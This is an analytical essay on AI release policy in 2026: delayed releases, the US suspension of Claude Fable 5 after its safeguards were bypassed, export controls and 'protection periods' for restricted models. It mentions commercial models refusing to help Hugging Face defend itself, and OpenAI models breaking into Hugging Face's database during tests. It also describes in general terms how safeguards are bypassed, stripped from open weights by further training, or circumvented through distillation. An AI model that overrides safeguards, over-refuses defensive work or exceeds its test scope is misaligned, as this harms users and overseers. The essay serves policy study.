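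Outsiders may not know that such a model exists. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company's policy obliged it to discuss the risks publicly within 30 days of some internal deployments. If the policy covered the internal deployment of Mythos, the deadline passed 12 days before Anthropic announced the model. The argument depends on how one reads the policy. Even a company that met the deadline, though, could use a new model for a month before the public learned about its risks.

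*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, argues that holding back public releases may make people less safe. Its main concern is an AI that becomes able to take over, whose aims would depend largely on the earlier model that did the research to build it inside the company. By the time anyone debated a public release, it would probably be too late to intervene. Delays also widen the gap between internal and public models, which concentrates power in the company and gives everyone else less warning of what is coming. The post tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

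The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that publicly released models speed up AI research elsewhere, because rivals can use them as researchers or distil them. It still argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. An early release seems hard to justify, because Mythos could attack major browsers and operating systems, Anthropic had no adequate safeguards, and repairs to that software had barely begun.

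The argument against delay is stronger when the delay is long and safeguards already exist. Fable 5 let the public see what a Mythos-class model could do in most subjects while classifiers restricted its hacking and biology skills. According to the post, a programme limited to selected partners, such as Glasswing, probably does not provide most of these benefits.

For models that can nearly automate AI research, the post proposes changing the order of the stages so that the public gets a model before the company uses it for that research. A company that did this alone would let its competitors use its best model for their research before it did, so it would probably need a law that bound them too. The waiting period in California's SB 27 would be a partial step toward such a law, although the bill doesn't require the developer to release the model during that period.

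## When a government decides who may use a model

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its public launch. Two weeks later OpenAI withheld its next model from the public at the government's request. Until then, American developers had largely decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it.

### June and July 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order giving federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for reviewing the most capable models before release. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users.

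At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* mentions reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

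The department had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that let approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June the department withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

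OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had requested the limit. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe a simple procedure in which OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and got feedback. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the White House cleared a wide launch after technical tests. The wide launch took place on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

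The limit applied only to customers, so it could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in came from OpenAI's own tests of models including GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new series.

### How serious was the failure?

Officials had some reason to worry on 12 June. Anthropic had called this class of model too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards, and someone had got past the safeguards within days of the launch. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official, quoted by the Atlantic Council, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, had little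 sympathy for Anthropic because he thought it had advertised its product as a munition.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The letter didn't explain the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which other public models would do without any trick. The company argued that if such a narrow failure justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release a new one.

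Later tests mostly support Anthropic. Weaker models reproduced the results in Amazon's report, and Anthropic says that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But officials didn't yet have those two weeks of test results on 12 June. The comparison with weaker models also covers only the flaws in the report, and a stronger model might have outperformed them if someone had used the same technique on a harder target.

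Even if the danger was serious, the directive was badly matched to it, because a safeguard that fails against a foreigner also fails against an American. As written, the directive left Fable 5 available to any criminal with a US passport, while cutting off British and German companies that used it to repair their software.

The government had no comparable failure to cite with GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the delay but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases.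 Anthropic asked for laws that apply equally to all frontier developers.

### Two legal tools

The letter to Anthropic imposed an "is informed" licence requirement under the export regulations, as Harvard Law Review explains. This kind of requirement lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first publishing a general rule. The letter also relied on the concept of a deemed export, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. An Anthropic engineer from Canada could therefore lose access to a model while working in San Francisco.

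It is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The user gets a reply but not the weights, much like a customer of the cloud services that the department has treated as outside the export rules since 2009. The House's remote access bill, described in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked authority over such use. The department could argue that some replies, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. That would be a good reason to block those replies, but it would do little to justify blocking a foreigner's harmless requests, such as one for a recipe.

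The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) avoids this problem by relying on developers' consent. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

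The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners' stage may last. If that stage lasted 63 days, the time between the start of Project Glasswing and the launch of Fable 5, the public could wait about three months in total.

The order also says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to impose such a requirement lawfully. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export law to get a similar result.

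### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended briefings. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only models that are closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. In September, a source told Axios that the government was effectively saying that companies know when they are making a new frontier model (Axios' second *Scoop*, 2026).

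Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, since the safeguards will be nearly finished too. But a review this late does nothing about the risks of internal use.

Excluding open models is harder to defend. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release matters most for these models. The framework also has little influence over Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. That is a fair point about foreign models, but it doesn't justify exempting American open models.

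Two government bodies do much of the technical work. The NSA decides which models are covered and has a key role in testing them. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests frontier models under agreements with developers, and it tested Fable 5's safeguards during the suspension. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

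CAISI can't restrict a model, and the executive order gives its parent agency only a consulting role. The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to run evaluations, because a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than an intelligence agency running classified tests. The Council concedes that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director. The NSA probably knows more about real attacks, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws. It would make sense for the NSA to supply evidence and CAISI to write the findings.

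Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the rules. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August briefing, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out. If a start-up and its investors don't know the threshold, they can't tell whether its next model will need a month of review.

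### Users abroad

The June directive did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet the directive barred British testers from the model. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, found it absurd that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China.

ICTRecht's *Export ban on Mythos and Fable 5*, a commentary by Dutch legal advisers, found it unclear which legal framework the United States had used. European businesses had to respond anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies with foreign staff or software that used Anthropic's API to check whether that software still depended on the suspended models. They could switch to Opus 4.8, which the directive didn't cover, so most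 of them kept a working service but at lower quality.

Foreign defenders waited longer than the public to regain access. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners. Many of those partners run critical systems, so this delay may have been the directive's most serious harm to safety.

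In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy connects the American rules to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on another government's permission. The August framework did little to reassure allies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that governments outside the process have to guess how it will work, including whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The more often Washington cuts off closed models without warning, the better an open Chinese model will look to a hospital in Lyon, since nobody can switch off a copy on the hospital's own machines.

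### What a better gate would need

The Atlantic Council proposes three reforms, which would have changed the Fable 5 case in several ways:

| | Fable 5 in June | The proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amazon's report, with no public threshold | Published criteria for dangerous abilities and serious failures |
| Decision | Commerce Department alone | Written finding by CAISI, which the department enforces |
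| Notice | Reportedly 90 minutes | A period set in advance |
| Duration | No end date; lifted after 18 days | 30 days, renewable only with new evidence |
| Appeal | Private negotiation | A formal way to contest or narrow the order |
| Oversight | No public explanation | Evidence to four congressional committees within 48 hours |

The department's export control chief told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require one to (S&P Global, 2026).

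Published criteria would be the most useful change. Anthropic has drafted some with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft criteria would score a safeguard failure on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique was easy to use but added no ability that weaker models lacked. Adding up the scores could therefore make a harmless technique look moderately dangerous. The government should take emergency action only when a failure adds ability, and use the other scores to judge how urgent that action is.

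Under this approach, if regulators compare each failure only with what is already on the market, they will use one badly protected model to excuse the next. They should also ask whether the existing tools are already causing harm. A company that helped write the criteria shouldn't score its own failures.

The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June suspension, which ended after 18 days, but it would stop officials from keeping a model offline while they negotiated about something else. A right of appeal matters more in the first few days, when a company loses customers and the evidence is weakest.

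An appeal would also help people trust a justified order. In February, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, but points out that nobody can rule out retaliation when the reasons are secret. It calls for mandatory disclosure and court review. It also argues that the directive made the later requests voluntary in name only. This is plausible, although Axios reports that OpenAI began working with officials on its release before the directive.

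Regulators also have to avoid punishing candour. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing test results with CAISI if those results can lead to a shutdown. Outside researchers might also hesitate to report a flaw if millions of people could lose access to the model as a result.

The clearest failure of the June order was that nobody could carry it out as written. Checking passports would not have been enough, because many people reach a model through another company's software, and Anthropic may know only that company. An order that a developer can't carry out precisely turns into a total ban, so before writing one, officials should ask which users or requests the developer can separate. Anthropic could separate requests by subject, at least roughly, so the government could have told it to send all programming and security work to an older model until it had fixed the safeguard.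 Programmers would have lost a lot, since the reported technique looked like ordinary debugging, but lawyers and historians could have kept using Fable 5.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese company would need permission to install such a model in a data centre in Singapore, but not to let users in Singapore query it on servers in China.

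A company can easily follow this rule because it knows where it installs its models. The ministry also published a draft before finalizing the rule, so companies can see what it covers. However, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that they must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The rule is better suited to keeping valuable technology in China than to preventing misuse, one of the ministry's stated aims, because it would do little to stop a foreign criminal from using a Chinese model through its API.

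The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. If that means developers need a licence before they publish the weights of a restricted model, Beijing could review open models before release and block them, which the American framework doesn't attempt.

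## How long a restriction lasts: copying, theft and cheaper training

Anthropic could keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but it couldn't stop other developers from building a similar model. A restriction on one model protects people only until someone can get the same ability without the restriction. The time until then is called the protection period. It ends when a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, a thief copies the restricted model's weights, a rival distils the ability into its own model, or users find a reliable way past the safeguards. Better algorithms shorten the period because they let developers with fewer chips reach the same ability sooner.

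### The earliest of four dates

The protection period P is the shortest of four times:

P = min(O, T, D, S)

Suppose a developer restricts a model that is very good at hacking, and its staff expect these dates:

| Event | Months after the restriction starts |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes an equal open-weight model (O) | 6 |
| Someone steals the weights (T) | 18 |
| A rival distils the ability (D) | 9 |
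| Users find a reliable way past the safeguards (S) | 3 |

The protection period is three months. If the developer makes its safeguards last six months, the period doubles. Making them last a year doesn't extend it further, because anyone can download an equally capable model after six months. Spending money to delay theft from month 18 to month 36 doesn't lengthen the period either.

The extra three months of protection could matter a lot. A hospital that takes four and a half months to become safe from a flaw would be exposed for six weeks if the protection lasted three months, but not if it lasted six.

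Security against theft is more valuable than it appears in the table because the real dates are uncertain. If there is a one-in-five chance that a thief takes the weights after one month, a restriction that would otherwise last six months lasts five on average (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1), so removing that risk adds a month on average. The dates also affect one another. If the open-weight developer learns partly by distilling the restricted company's models, blocking distillation might push its release from month six to month eight, even though distillation alone would not have ended the restriction first.

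How long a restriction lasts also depends on the attacker. A government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, whereas any criminal can download published weights. A developer should therefore estimate this separately for each kind of attacker. Theft might end the protection against a hostile state long before an open-weight model ends it against a ransomware gang.

### How far open models trail

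Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the day an open model that scored as well had its weights released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored level with Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

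An average over several months depends less on the date chosen. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. That lag equaled 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so models can improve a lot in four months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates a similar lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete.

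Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that figure for Z.AI's GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that the Moonshot model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published the model's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. The same model was only two months behind on Raschka's general measure. The lag may be longer for hacking partly because Moonshot removed security material from the model's later training.

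The protection period for Mythos Preview was also about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in late September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. They work at Anthropic, which had predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. One company had published such a model's weights by mid-September. Barry's figure suggests GLM-5.3 may have been slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, in which case the protection period was somewhat longer.

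All these lags are measured from a closed model's release, but Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Counting those weeks would lengthen the lag, but outside defenders couldn't use them to prepare.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. AISI also warns against applying its results to other abilities. An open model that is seven months behind in hacking could be level, or two years behind, in designing pathogens.

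Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as Opus 4.5, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. If the attacker ran the model on private machines, no provider would be counting the requests.

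The largest open models still need several expensive chips to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an August 2025 study found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. People with only a home computer therefore get a given ability some months after people who can rent a server.

### Why safeguards don't survive a download

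Classifiers and account checks run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model comes without them. The copy still has the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but this tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a little further training can remove it and leave the knowledge intact. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, though mainly for facts and not for skills such as hacking.

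Attackers may not need to retrain the model. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and chose the techniques, so the comparison deserves some caution. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

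### Twenty-nine million exchanges

A rival can distil a closed model through the service that ordinary customers use. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges.

If each answer had 1,000 tokens, 29 million exchanges would produce 29 billion tokens of training data. Training a model that uses 32 billion weights per token on this data once would take about 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP, by the 6ND formula. That is 0.2% of the compute needed to train the same model on 15 trillion tokens, so a limit on chips would hardly hinder this step.

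Limits on requests would hinder distillation more. One account would need more than 13 months to send 29 million requests at Anthropic's lowest limit, and five days at its highest. But an account running at full speed day and night would be easy to notice, so a careful distiller would use many accounts.

The number of exchanges shows how large the alleged campaign was, but not how much any Alibaba model learned from it. A student model can learn only from the answers it gets, and a rival who asks Fable 5 about offensive hacking gets answers from the weaker Opus 4.8. A rival can't distil a model it can't access, so Anthropic also delayed distillation of Mythos Preview by giving it only to selected partners, as long as none of them passed on its answers.

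### Protecting the weights from thieves

Theft gives the thief the whole model at once. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and a few days |
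| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in a standard operation | $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | $1 billion and several years |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the software through which people use the model. It expected that reaching the highest security level would take years and require help from national security agencies.

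When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly matches RAND's third security level. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model takes up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying it takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. But a company's description of its controls is weaker evidence than tests in which outsiders try to steal the weights.

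The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites no confirmed public case of model theft. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy would try to leave no trace and the victim might not announce the loss. A developer could believe its restriction still worked months after a rival state had copied the model.

RAND also defined its levels by what human attackers could do with a given budget. If AI lets a criminal group with $1 million do what used to cost a state agency $10 million, a company that designed its security for the third level will face fourth-level attacks, and will have to improve its security just to keep the expected date of theft from moving earlier. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production database in July.

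### A rise in attacks since September

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. It reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agents work fast, search exhaustively and learn from their failures. They are also noisy, so for now defenders can easily detect them. The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks.

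GLM-5.3's weights became available at about the same time, which fits the end of a protection period. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, many of which older models could probably have found too. Better hacking software or closer attention from investigators could also explain part of the rise. Attackers who bought access from resellers may not have used open models. For them, the restriction failed because providers didn't know who was using their accounts.

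The NCSC's report shows that restrictions on closed models didn't prevent a rise in attacks, but it can't show whether they delayed or reduced it, because nobody can observe what would have happened if developers had made different choices about publishing weights. Attacks might have risen five months earlier if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, and more slowly if Z.AI had never published GLM-5.3's. They might also have risen about the same in both cases.

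The period before the rise in attacks is slightly more informative, because large-scale repairs seem to have started before large-scale attacks, as supporters of early access for defenders had hoped. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, from 3 November, the NCSC's head said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month. Experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Nobody knows how many of these repairs depended on restricted models.

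A better test would count successful AI-assisted attacks on software that Project Glasswing's partners had repaired and on similar software they hadn't. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was unusually important and therefore attractive to attackers.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of serious harm. He revisited the question on 30 October, after a series of critical flaws had become public, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in the software industry. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step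 in an attack.

His evidence is also hard to interpret because defenders had been repairing software with Mythos Preview for about five months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If GLM-5.3 did little harm, the reason may be that people had exaggerated the danger or that the repairs had worked.

### Would more openness be safer?

Supporters of open models argue that restrictions can hinder defenders more than attackers. A criminal can ignore the rules and buy access from a reseller, while an honest security researcher waits for approval. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's own teams, requires access to a model's weights. Companies also need models that they can run on their own machines and that no provider can change or switch off. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in this way during the July break-in, after commercial models had refused to help.

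Mozilla adds that open models serve people whom commercial developers ignore. For example, a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. These are good reasons not to restrict small, specialised models, but they don't justify publishing a model that can break into a hospital's computer systems.

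The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. It also quotes Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, who considers this overstated. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an NCSC official warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can crash a server and try again, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the machines that hold its patients' records. Giving both sides the same model would therefore help the attackers more, at least for now.

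Mozilla's programmers publish security fixes for the Firefox browser before the update reaches users. In October, Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Defenders had the same model, but users couldn't install the fixes until Mozilla shipped the update.

The usual reply to the case for openness is that even a short delay helps if people use it, but how much it helps depends on how fast they work. At the rate of Project Glasswing's first six weeks, maintainers of open-source software would have patched in five months only about 7% of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had probably found. Companies that repair their own code are much faster, and the maintainers may have sped up, but five months was probably too short for much of the software that everyone relies on.

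Defenders can get more from a short delay by changing how they work. If Mozilla shortened the time between publishing a fix and shipping the update, Firefox users would be safer from every later model too. A hospital that learns to install updates within a week instead of three months gains more than it would from most extensions of the protection period.

Open-weight developers could also extend the period themselves. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November, so defenders had at most five weeks with the hosted version before that. If Moonshot had waited six months to publish the weights, customers could have used the hosted version meanwhile, and the company could have corrected the model's safeguards or withdrawn it. Researchers who needed the weights could have had them early under supervision. Moonshot would have lost some of its appeal to users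 who want their own copy, so it would be more likely to wait if DeepSeek and Z.AI did too.
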